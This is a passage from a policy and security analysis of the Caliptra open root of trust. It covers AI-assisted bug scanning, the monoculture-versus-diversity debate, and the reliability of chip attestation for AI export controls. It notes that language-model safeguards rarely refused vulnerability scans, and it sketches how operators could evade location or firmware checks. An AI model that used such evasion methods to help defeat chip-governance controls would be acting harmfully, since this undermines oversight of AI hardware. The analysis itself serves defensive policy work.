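Both models missed ten of the bugs that were fixed without a CVE. Finding most of them requires knowledge from outside the file under review. For example, one kind of disk encryption uses a key with two halves, and a US standard requires the halves to differ. Caliptra didn't check that they differed, but the code looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Another bug left some of the chip's identity keys without write protection, and Mjolnir had difficulty with protections that must hold across restarts.

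A single scan is also a poor guide to which bugs remain. Over five scans of the main firmware with the same model, Mjolnir reported flaws in 25 places, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. The 34 known bugs exclude any that nobody has found, so recall on the hardest bugs may be even lower.

The list shows that the advisories cover only a small part of the record. For every bug with a CVE, developers fixed almost six without one. Some of these concerned unfinished features or defences against unlikely attacks, but others directly affect attestation. One command recorded a measurement supplied by the caller instead of the one Caliptra had verified. Another bug left the chip's operating mode out of two measurements, so a verifier could not have relied on them to distinguish subsystem mode from passive mode. According to their descriptions, at least eight of the bugs without a CVE were in the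 ROM, which an update can't change.

### New bugs and the RTL scan

Across all its tests, Mjolnir produced 64 reports that maintainers confirmed as previously unknown security bugs: 46 in Caliptra, eight in OpenTitan and ten in OpenPRoT, a firmware project for chips that protect whole servers. The number of distinct bugs is smaller, because 37 of the reports came from repeated scans of Caliptra's main firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates between scans. They have withheld the details until developers can fix the bugs.

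Only one of the tests covered RTL. Mjolnir scanned the top level of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, about 23,500 lines in 100 files, for $146. It reported five flaws and wrote a simulation to demonstrate each, and the maintainers confirmed all five. The result is encouraging for hardware, but it comes from a single scan, and nobody knows how many flaws the scan missed.

The simulations also run one module at a time, so they can't demonstrate a flaw that depends on the whole chip. They can't reproduce a voltage glitch or a leak through power consumption either. Mjolnir can report that a required glitch defence is missing from the code, but it can't test whether an existing one works in silicon. It also demonstrated a supposed flaw in Caliptra's control-unit firmware using a software model, but the real hardware blocks the access.

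MacDonald and colleagues did not scan Caliptra's own RTL. According to the project's 2025 slides, the RTL, ROM and firmware were audited under OCP S.A.F.E., but those audits cannot have covered ROM 2.1.0, which came out in 2026.

NCC Group found 11 flaws in the DPE service in 2023, whereas Mjolnir reported none in 2026. The code may have improved, since the developers fixed the flaws NCC Group found. But Mjolnir may also have dismissed real flaws. Its auditor agents raised seven possible ones, and its reviewer agent dismissed them all, as it had dismissed eight real bugs in the known-bug test.

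### Weak code or effective scrutiny

The recurring mistakes in this record could be read as a sign that Caliptra's code is weak. In five of the 34 known bugs, a command failed to check whether the caller had permission, which suggests that each programmer had to remember to add the check. Three of the 34 are time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, the same class as the ROM race that NCC Group reported in its 2023 audit. A team that had fully learned from that audit would probably have searched the new ROM for similar flaws before releasing it.

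The other reading is that people found many bugs because they looked hard, and how soon Caliptra's flaws became public supports this. Flaws in the TPM reference code went unpublished for about six to twelve years. The oldest affected Caliptra build in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) dates from November 2025, seven months before the advisory, and CVE-2026-11835 became public about six months after its first affected build. The comparison somewhat favors Caliptra, whose affected software is too new to contain a ten-year-old bug. Still, a flaw that lasts months has far less chance to spread into products than one that lasts a decade.

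The bug count doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because there is no comparable count for closed designs. Outsiders can't go through the change history of AMD's Secure Processor or Infineon's library to count the fixes that had no advisory. Svenda and colleagues found an Intel flaw that disappeared from later firmware without any public notice. If Caliptra had been closed, the public might have seen five advisories and not known about the other 29 bugs.

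For the firmware, scrutiny seems the better explanation. Nvidia's security team, the maintainers and an AI tool found real flaws that the developers could correct with updates. The ROM record is less reassuring. The 2023 audit caught a serious race condition before version 1.0, but in 2026 the project released a ROM with a related flaw and fixed it only afterwards. Scrutiny of ROM has to come before the chip is manufactured, and the public record doesn't show whether it came early enough.

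### Attackers with the same tools

Mjolnir's code is public, and a scan costs between $8 and $180, so an attacker can run the same search. The models' safeguards did little to stop the search, as the researchers recorded only 11 refusals in 34 scans. MacDonald and colleagues argue that attackers can already get similar results from general-purpose models, and that projects gain more from finding bugs before release.

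That argument is persuasive for firmware, where the developers can scan each change before anyone else sees a finished release. But attackers can also read the fixes in the change history to find corrected bugs, as the researchers did, and then look for chips that still run the old version. An integrator that watches only for advisories would have no warning of the 29 bugs without a CVE.

A ROM becomes easier to attack once it is in silicon, because it stays the same while the AI models used to find bugs improve. Switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon raised the number of known bugs found from 10 to 17, and a server chip may stay in use for years. A data-centre operator that wanted to evade a rule could rescan the published ROM with each new model until it found a usable flaw.

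Keeping the code secret would slow this down but not prevent it. An attacker would first have to extract the ROM or firmware from a chip, and encrypted updates make that harder, as Quarkslab found with TPMs. But the Berlin researchers broke AMD's closed Secure Processor, and MacDonald and colleagues cite several AI systems that look for flaws in compiled firmware without its source code. The maker of a closed design can run the same tools on its own source, but its rivals' security teams and outside researchers can't help. Because Nvidia's team had Caliptra's code, it could find flaws that would also have affected AMD, Google and Microsoft.

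## Whether separate designs fail separately

When Caliptra's developers fix a bug, every chipmaker that uses the design can benefit, but a bug they miss reaches all of those chipmakers too. Separate designs avoid this only if they have different flaws. The main cases so far compare as follows:

| Case | Layer that failed | Shared between makers? | Open? | Makers affected | Could an update repair it? |
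|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TPM-FAIL* | Elliptic-curve code | No | No | 2 of the 4 tested | Yes |
| Intel's predictable signatures | Signing code | No | No | 1 | Yes, but old keys stayed exposed |
| *faulTPM* | ROM and hardware of AMD's Secure Processor | No | No | 1 | No |
| CVE-2023-1017 and 1018 | TPM reference code | Yes | Yes | At least 4 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-2884 | TPM reference code | Yes | Yes | At least 6 | Yes, though some products will get no fix |
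| CVE-2026-6726 | TPM reference code | Yes | Yes | At least 2 | Yes |
| ROCA | Infineon's cryptographic library | Among Infineon's customers | No | 1 chipmaker, many brands | In TPMs, but owners also needed new keys |
| EUCLEAK | Infineon's cryptographic library | Among Infineon's customers | No | 1 chipmaker, several brands | Not in YubiKeys already sold |
| Caliptra's 2023 signature-check race | ROM | Yes | Yes | None; fixed before version 1.0 | Not needed |
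| CVE-2026-5818 | Caliptra firmware | Yes | Yes | Not public | Yes |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Caliptra ROM | Yes | Yes | Not public | No |

Flaws in shared code affected more makers. ROM flaws are permanent in both AMD's own design and Caliptra, so whether owners could repair their chips depended more on the layer containing the flaw than on whether the code was shared.

The table may understate how often separate designs have the same flaw. When someone finds a bug in the TPM reference code, CERT/CC asks dozens of companies whether they are affected, but nobody routinely checks whether a mistake in AMD's ROM also exists in a rival's closed ROM. *TPM-FAIL* did run the same test on four separate designs, and two failed.

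### The argument for diversity

The best-known case for diversity in computer security is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. It distinguishes redundancy from diversification. Spare computers help if one breaks down at random, but not against an attack that works on all of them. It argues that society needs different kinds of computers to withstand such attacks, just as farmers grow more than one crop in case of blight. Its main evidence was worms such as Slammer, which spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. The report's publisher was an industry association that had already criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case.

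Geer repeated the argument that year in a magazine debate, Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*. Aucsmith objected that diversity costs money and makes systems more complex. An airline standardises its fleet to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

Schneier, one of the seven authors, later qualified their position in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that two operating systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and that using two may even make a network less secure, because an attacker can get in through either. He also argued that experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. He added that computers with the same software still differ in their settings and surroundings, which is partly why the Storm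 worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets.

The US Air Force faced the same choice when it planned to standardise its desktop computers, and asked for a workshop on the risks. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), found that standardisation helps against attacks on badly configured machines because experts can prepare one configuration carefully. But it makes attacks on programming errors worse because every machine has the same errors. The workshop recommended adopting the standard system and using automated tools to vary it, for example by randomising where each computer keeps its data in memory. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended this combination again.

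Caliptra would gain less from that approach. Its integrators do much of the configuration themselves and can still make mistakes in it. Automated variation is also hard to apply to a ROM that every chipmaker is supposed to copy exactly.

The debate was mainly about worms, which do the most damage when every machine is vulnerable. But a data-centre operator trying to evade a rule needs only one vulnerable type of chip. Diversity makes it less likely that all types are vulnerable at once, but it can make it more likely that at least one is. The size of both effects depends on whether separate designs fail independently.

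### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had tested the assumption that separate designs fail separately long before the monoculture debate. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input, so the majority answer should be much more reliable than any single version.

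*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

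The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To find how many coincident failures to expect, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

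About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Drawing programmers from two universities did not help, as all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

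The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, blamed the result on careless development methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the critics had published no test showing that better methods produced independence. An experiment led by NASA had also found that failures were not independent, using 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the one the critics recommended.

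### Diversity without independence

Programs that do not fail independently can still be safer together. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the 1986 data that a vote among three versions failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single version. Based on the published failure rates, it would have failed about 600 times less often if the versions had failed independently.

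The size of the benefit is also hard to predict. The NASA experiment tested the programs under six sets of conditions, and voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64. The factor was below five in the four sets where single programs were most reliable. Diversity may therefore help less with components that are already reliable, such as carefully reviewed security chips, although the Knight and Leveson data show the opposite trend.

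*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

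Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A group of three in which two programs shared the geometric mistake still failed about as often as either of those two alone.

Attackers look for unusual inputs, and separate programs seem to fail less independently on those inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among the programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and about 25% when all the programs came from one model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum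 size. Most of the models were old or small by late 2026, so the percentages may have changed. But if rival chipmakers write their firmware with the same AI model, their separate designs may share more flaws than designs by separate human teams.

Voting has no equivalent for AI chips. A verifier gets one report from one chip and can't use four rival chips to check it. Random inputs are also a poor model of an attack. A fault that appears once in a million random inputs hardly affects reliability, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. The 1986 result more relevant to security is that about half of the faults involved more than one program.

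### Correlated flaws in hardware

There is much less evidence about separately designed chips. The closest equivalent to Knight and Leveson's experiment is the TPM survey by Svenda and colleagues, in which TPMs from three of the six makers had timing leaks. Like the students in that experiment, these three makers had written their code separately from one specification, and the task had a well-known difficult part. But six makers are too few to test independence statistically, and some may have bought or copied code from the same source without saying so.

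There is more data on main processors. Intel and AMD publish errata, lists of design bugs found after a chip is on sale. *RemembERR*, a database of these lists from 2008 to 2022, contains 743 distinct bugs for Intel and 385 for AMD. Its total of 1,128 is the sum of the two, so it counts no bug as common to both companies. This is weak evidence that the designs fail independently, because the companies can describe the same design mistake in different words.

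The same data show that processors from one company can share bugs. Intel's 743 bugs appeared 2,057 times in its documents, or almost three times each on average, partly because one bug can be listed for several processors. Buying two generations of chips from one maker may therefore provide little diversity.

### Five vendors in numbers

A simple example shows how much depends on correlation. The probabilities in it are invented. Suppose five vendors each design their own root of trust, and each design has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, including any mistake in connecting it to the rest of the chip. If the flaws are independent:

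P(at least one weak) = 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

P(all five weak) = 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

If all five vendors use one shared design with the same 20% chance of being weak, they are either all weak or all sound, so the chance that at least one is weak and the chance that all are weak are both 20%. On average, one vendor in five is weak whether the designs are shared or separate, so sharing changes only how likely vendors are to be weak together.

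Vendors that share a design still have to integrate it. If each has a further 5% chance of a serious integration flaw, independent of the others, all five are sound only if the shared design and all five integrations are sound:

P(at least one weak) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁵ = 38%

The chance that all five are weak stays at 20%, because five separate integration flaws are very unlikely. The shared model keeps its advantage on the first measure until each vendor's chance of an integration flaw reaches about 16%, where the two models are equal at 67%.

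Now suppose the separate designs are correlated. In the simplest model, there is a probability c that the vendors all think alike, in which case they are either all weak or all sound. Otherwise their flaws are independent. Each design still has a 20% chance of a flaw, and the correlation between any two is c:

P(at least one weak) = 0.2c + 0.67(1 − c)

P(all five weak) = 0.2c + 0.0003(1 − c)

The table adds two cases in which better auditing has made the shared design safer:

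| Model | At least one weak | All five weak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate designs, independent | 67% | 0.03% |
| Separate designs, correlation 0.25 | 55% | 5% |
| Separate designs, correlation 0.5 | 44% | 10% |
| Separate designs, correlation 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Shared design, perfect integration | 20% | 20% |
| Shared design, 5% integration flaws | 38% | 20% |
| Shared design with a 10% chance of a flaw, 5% integration flaws | 30% | 10% |
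| Shared design with a 5% chance of a flaw, 5% integration flaws | 26% | 5% |

Correlation moves the separate designs towards the shared case on both measures. It lowers the chance that at least one vendor is weak, because weak designs increasingly occur together. The chance that all five fail is much more sensitive to correlation. A correlation of 0.25 raises it from 0.03% to 5%, a more than 150-fold increase.

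The exact figures depend on how mistakes cluster. If the vendors' common level of risk varied smoothly instead of being all or nothing, the same correlation of 0.25 could give 51% and 1.6%. Measuring the correlation would therefore not be enough to compare the models.

### How far pooled auditing could lower the risk

Five vendors with separate designs need five audits to examine each design once. If they share a design, the same money pays for five audits of it. Suppose the 20% is the risk that remains after one audit, and each further audit finds half of the remaining serious flaws. Four more audits would reduce the risk to about 1%. The chance of at least one weak vendor would fall only to 24%, and even a perfect shared design would leave it at 23%, because the risk from integration would remain.

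Auditors, however, may miss the same things, just as programmers make the same mistakes. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. The AI scans of Caliptra by MacDonald and colleagues suggest the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash found none of the 17 known bugs that Gemini 4 Argon had missed. If the two scans had been independent, it should have found about five.

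A shared design also attracts more attackers. Geer argued in 2003 that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew nearly all attacks. The 20% in the example is the chance that a flaw exists, and sharing the design may raise the chance that someone finds and exploits that flaw.

### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

The TPM cases suggest that 20% is too low an estimate of the chance that a separate design has a serious flaw, at least if the attacker has the machine. In mid-2019, five makers all had TPMs in use with such a flaw. Those from Intel, ST and Nuvoton had timing leaks, Infineon's were vulnerable to EUCLEAK, and AMD's were vulnerable to voltage glitches. Researchers published some of these flaws only years later. If each maker had an independent 20% chance of a serious flaw, all five would have one at the same time in about one case in 3,000. If the chance were 80% each,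 all five would in about one case in three.

The makers' flaws may have been correlated, or serious flaws may simply have been common. One group of five makers is not enough evidence to tell which. An attacker would also have needed several different methods, two of which required physical access, whereas a single method could have worked against all five if they had shared one broken ROM.

The record for a shared design is even shorter, because Caliptra is only one design. The cases show that integration matters, since the same two-byte overwrite in the TPM reference code threatened different data in different products, but they don't show whether 5% is realistic for integration.

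The correlation between failures in separate roots of trust is probably above zero, but nobody has measured it. In 2000, Littlewood and colleagues called the measurement of dependence an open question, and in 2007 the Air Force workshop found no principled way to measure diversity. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. Similarly, if the true chance that all five vendors in the example are weak were 0.03%, researchers would need about 3,000 groups of five to expect to see it once.

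Integration flaws would be easier to count. Auditors who review chips that include Caliptra could record whether each serious flaw came from the shared design or the chipmaker's own work, but no such count is public.

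## What AI chip governance would gain and lose under each model

Governments are starting to write rules that depend on knowing where AI chips are and what they run, although nobody has measured how often separately designed roots of trust fail together. Such rules might ask a chip for four kinds of proof:

| Question | Evidence from the chip | What could make the evidence false |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | A signature from a key that only this chip holds | A copied key, or a certificate for a key outside any chip |
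| Where is it? | The time it takes to answer | A copied key, or a root of trust removed from the machine |
| What firmware is it running? | Signed hashes | A ROM flaw, or firmware that nobody measured |
| What has its owner used it for? | Records kept by the firmware | Any of the above |

Researchers have proposed several controls that rely on such proofs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the think tank CNAS, proposes building controls into AI chips and notes that many chips already have much of the necessary hardware. Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2024) examined chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, and chips that connect only to a fixed group of other chips, to prevent buyers from combining small purchases into a large cluster. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a record of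 the AI model they are training, so that inspectors can compare these records with the developer's account of the training.

Makers could build these controls with either a shared design or a common specification. In both cases, an operator that can run its own firmware can remove the licence check or falsify the record.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

The US Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last sign-off on 3 December. Congress passes a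 defence bill every year, so the Act will probably become law soon, but it had not by 4 December.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines the term to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the other options are signals from the chip and "company attestations", meaning declarations by a company rather than reports signed by a chip. The quoted definition does not require a root of trust, so it is much looser than the TPM specification.

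The department would have one year to impose the requirement, a deadline also found in the text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. The March text limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which probably excludes anything that needs a new chip design. Tougher mechanisms could follow after a study, but Rehman calculates that they might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. A requirement for Caliptra, or any other specific root of trust, would fit better in that later stage.

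In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

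EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses data from the server and the delay in communicating with it. A delay can limit how far away a chip is, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

d ≤ 200 × (t − p) / 2

A verifier can work out the maximum distance between its server and a chip by timing the chip's answer to a question and subtracting the shortest time in which the chip can produce that answer. If the remainder is 0.32 milliseconds, the chip is at most 32 kilometres (20 miles) away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives 20 miles as the best accuracy to expect, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building.

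An error of one millisecond in p changes the limit by 100 kilometres. Intel's firmware TPM took about 130 milliseconds to produce a signature in the *TPM-FAIL* tests, so even a small variation in its signing time would spoil the measurement. A specification could require every maker's chips to answer quickly and with a fixed delay, without requiring common RTL.

The check also fails if the key can leave the chip. An operator with a copy of the key could leave an ordinary computer at the approved address to answer the questions, and ship the accelerator elsewhere. With a discrete TPM, the operator would not need to copy the key, because they could remove the TPM from the server and leave it at the approved address. Caliptra is part of the chip it reports on, so an operator can't separate the two this way.

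### Evaders can choose their supplier

An operator that plans to break a rule can buy the chip that is easiest to subvert. Among the TPMs in the *TPM-FAIL* tests, that would have been Intel's, whose key took the least time to recover. Operators would have the same choice under the Chip Security Act if Commerce accepted different mechanisms from different makers.

A shared design removes some of this choice. Every maker's chip would check signatures and handle keys the same way, although glitch detectors and fuses would still differ. The verifier would also know more about each chip. With separate designs, the verifier could in principle set a high standard and reject any chip that fell short, but a signed report does not show how well a chip resists attack.

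The benefit disappears if the operator can buy chips the rule doesn't cover, such as accelerators sold before it took effect or made by a company that never joined. The rule would have to forbid such chips in declared data centres, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres.

### One flaw can discredit every chip

A flaw in a shared design could leave a treaty body with no reliable firmware reports. Its members would have to suspend the rule, accept each other's word or send inspectors everywhere at once. With separate designs, they would probably still have reliable reports from most makers, and could ask operators to move sensitive work to those makers' chips.

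The two advantages apply at different times. While only the evader knows about a flaw, diversity gives little protection, because the evader needs only one weak type of chip. Diversity helps most after the flaw becomes public, when the verifier needs some chips it can still trust.

A rule that relies on diverse designs works only if the designs differ, and brand names do not show whether they do. The rule should therefore require makers to disclose which outside code and circuits their roots of trust contain. Otherwise a verifier could believe it was relying on five separate designs when there were only two.

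### What an inspector has to examine

Let D be the work of examining a root of trust in full, and I the work of checking how one maker has connected it to the rest of the chip. For n makers, the totals are:

shared design: D + nI

separate designs: nD + nI

Sharing saves (n − 1)D, whatever the value of I. With invented figures of 12 person-months for D and six for I, five makers would take 42 person-months with a shared design and 90 with separate ones.

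D includes the time an inspector needs to learn how a design is supposed to work. MacDonald and colleagues classify 15 of their 34 known Caliptra bugs as failures to check permissions, identities or signatures, or as race conditions of the kind in CVE-2026-11835. To recognise such a bug, an inspector has to know which parts of the chip the root of trust should trust. With five designs, inspectors would have to learn five sets of trust rules.

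Getting permission to inspect a design may be harder than finding the labour to do it. A US chipmaker is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors its confidential RTL, and a Chinese chipmaker has the same reason to refuse American inspectors. If the design is open, each government can have its own experts examine it at home, and needs to negotiate access only to check how it was integrated into a chip. Each government can also choose its tools. Mjolnir normally sends code to an AI company, but MacDonald and colleagues note that a project can instead run open-weight models on its own computers. A maker of a closed design could let inspectors run such a scan on its premises without letting them take the code away.

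No such scan covers the integration. Mjolnir assumes that the hardware outside the code it examines behaves as specified, and inspectors would have to check that assumption separately for each chipmaker.

### Who can repair the chips, and how fast

A shared design can simplify firmware updates, though it does not make a ROM repairable. One team writes the correction, and if every maker uses the published firmware unchanged, the flawed version has the same hash on all their chips. A verifier can then reject it everywhere with one entry in a list. With separate designs, the verifier needs a list of versions for each maker.

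Delivering a fix still depends on each chip maker and server builder, and fixes for the 2025 flaw in the TPM reference code arrived at very different times. A treaty could set a deadline after which the verifier rejects the old firmware, but it would then also reject chips belonging to honest owners whose supplier missed the deadline.

Under both models, each maker still runs the certificate authority that certifies its own chips, so keys also have to be revoked separately for each maker. A verifier that learns of a stolen key has to reject that chip's certificate, or every certificate for the model if the makers' common secret has leaked. The verifier would need to know which chips exist and who has them. The March text of the Chip Security Act lets Commerce keep a record of this for exported chips, and Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could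 use it.

The verifier also has to hear about flaws quickly. The non-profit company lowRISC maintains OpenTitan, the other major open root of trust. According to OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required lowRISC since September 2026 to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. lowRISC must also send an assessment within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix.

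That duty might not cover a treaty violation, because the policy's definition requires a malicious actor to run code or enter a system "without authorization". A data-centre operator that subverts its own chips has authorised its own attack. The Chip Security Act comes closer to what a treaty would need, because it would require a report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering.

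### A ROM flaw in a million chips

Suppose a treaty covers a million accelerators, 200,000 from each of five makers. Each chip must prove every month that it is running approved firmware. A researcher publishes a ROM flaw similar to CVE-2026-11835. The flaw lets an operator who controls the firmware around the root of trust run unapproved code inside the root of trust while the chip reports the approved hash. The unapproved code can use the chip's private keys, which stay in hardware, but can't read them.

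If the five makers have separate designs and one has the flaw, the verifier can't trust the firmware reports from that maker's 200,000 chips. It can probably trust those from the other 800,000, but it should check whether their makers made the same mistake. With the invented figures from the five-vendor calculation and a correlation of 0.25, learning that one maker's design is weak doubles the chance that any given one of the others is weak, from 20% to 40%. The other four makers may all say that their ROMs are unaffected, but if the ROMs are closed, the verifier can't confirm this without access to them. Such assurances may be incomplete, as Nuvoton's first one about the 2023 TPM flaws was.

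CVE-2026-11835 affects only chips that use the 2.1 ROM in subsystem mode. If all five makers built their chips that way, the verifier has to distrust the firmware reports from all one million chips. If two makers used an older ROM or passive mode, only 600,000 chips would be in doubt, but the verifier would have to rely on the makers to say which ROM and mode their chips use.

Some evidence remains reliable under both models. Because the keys have not leaked, a valid signature still shows that a particular genuine chip answered, and a fast enough answer still puts an upper limit on how far away that chip is. The treaty body could therefore still count chips and check which country they are in. It could keep applying a rule about smuggling largely as before, but not a rule about firmware or the records that firmware keeps.

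The affected chips would also differ in how easy they were to exploit, because the operator first has to take over the surrounding firmware, much of which each maker writes for itself. Chips with sound firmware would be harder to subvert, even with the flawed ROM, but the verifier could not rely on this protection for the whole life of the chips.

The flaw also casts doubt on old reports. It was in the chips when they left the factory, so an operator that found it earlier could have been cheating for years. The archived reports would look the same whether or not it had cheated.

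The treaty body could send inspectors to make up for the lost evidence. Suppose they can tell on site whether a chip is running unapproved firmware, and that m of the N doubtful chips are. If the inspectors choose k chips at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is about:

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

To have a 95% chance of detecting 2,000 such chips, they would need to check about 300 if 200,000 chips are in doubt, and about 1,500 if a million are. The outcomes compare as follows:

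| | Separate designs, one flawed | Shared design, same ROM in every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips whose firmware reports are in doubt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Identity and approximate location | Still credible | Still credible |
| Main question for the makers | Do the other four ROMs have the same flaw? | Which ROM version and mode does each chip have? |
| Random inspections needed | About 300 | About 1,500 |

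The figure of 1,500 is large but not hopeless, provided the treaty already lets inspectors arrive without warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for mentioning only "periodic" audits, since an operator that knows the date can move chips beforehand.

A flaw that let operators extract keys by glitching their own chips, as the Berlin researchers did with AMD's, could do more damage. It would also put in doubt the identity and location of every chip an operator could have opened. In the shared model, that might again include chips from all five makers, unless some had good glitch detectors. A leak of the obfuscation key, which protects the secrets in Caliptra's fuses, would affect only one maker's chips, or only one of its chip models, because each maker chooses its own key.

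### Makers outside the founding group

Some makers might not agree to share a design, though the comparison so far assumes that all five would. Caliptra's four founders control its main technical decisions and its trademark, so a rival that wanted to change the ROM would have to persuade them or stop using the Caliptra name. Similarly, anyone may build the OpenTitan design, but a maker needs the project's approval to call its product OpenTitan, and the project currently sets the conditions case by case.

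A Chinese AI chip maker such as Huawei would find these terms much harder to accept. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing hidden controls, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing also condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence act. Chinese officials would probably have the same suspicion about a root of trust designed by four American companies and required by a rule that began in Washington.

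Open code weakens that objection because Chinese engineers could read all of it. Chinese companies have also adopted foreign open hardware before, such as RISC-V, a free instruction set for processors that began at a Californian university. Both Caliptra and OpenTitan use RISC-V processors. But RISC-V is a specification, and Chinese companies design their own processors to follow it. Accepting someone else's finished ROM, without the right to change it, would be a larger concession than adopting a specification.

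Cryptography is a more practical obstacle. China has its own national algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing, and Caliptra supports neither. A maker that added them would break the as-is rule. The TPM 2.0 specification has identifiers for the Chinese algorithms and lets each maker choose which to implement. A Chinese company, Nationz Technologies, already makes TPMs. China also has its own equivalent of the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module.

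The most plausible arrangement is therefore for Chinese makers to write their own implementation of a common standard. They could also modify a copy of an open design. The copy would lose the Caliptra or OpenTitan name, but foreign inspectors could compare it with the original and focus on the differences, which would take much less work than examining an unfamiliar design.

China might also refuse both and accept only inspections of data centres. In any case, governments that distrust each other may give little weight to a signature from a chip that the other side designed and made. Shared RTL would not solve this problem, since a factory could alter the layout.

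### Combining the two models

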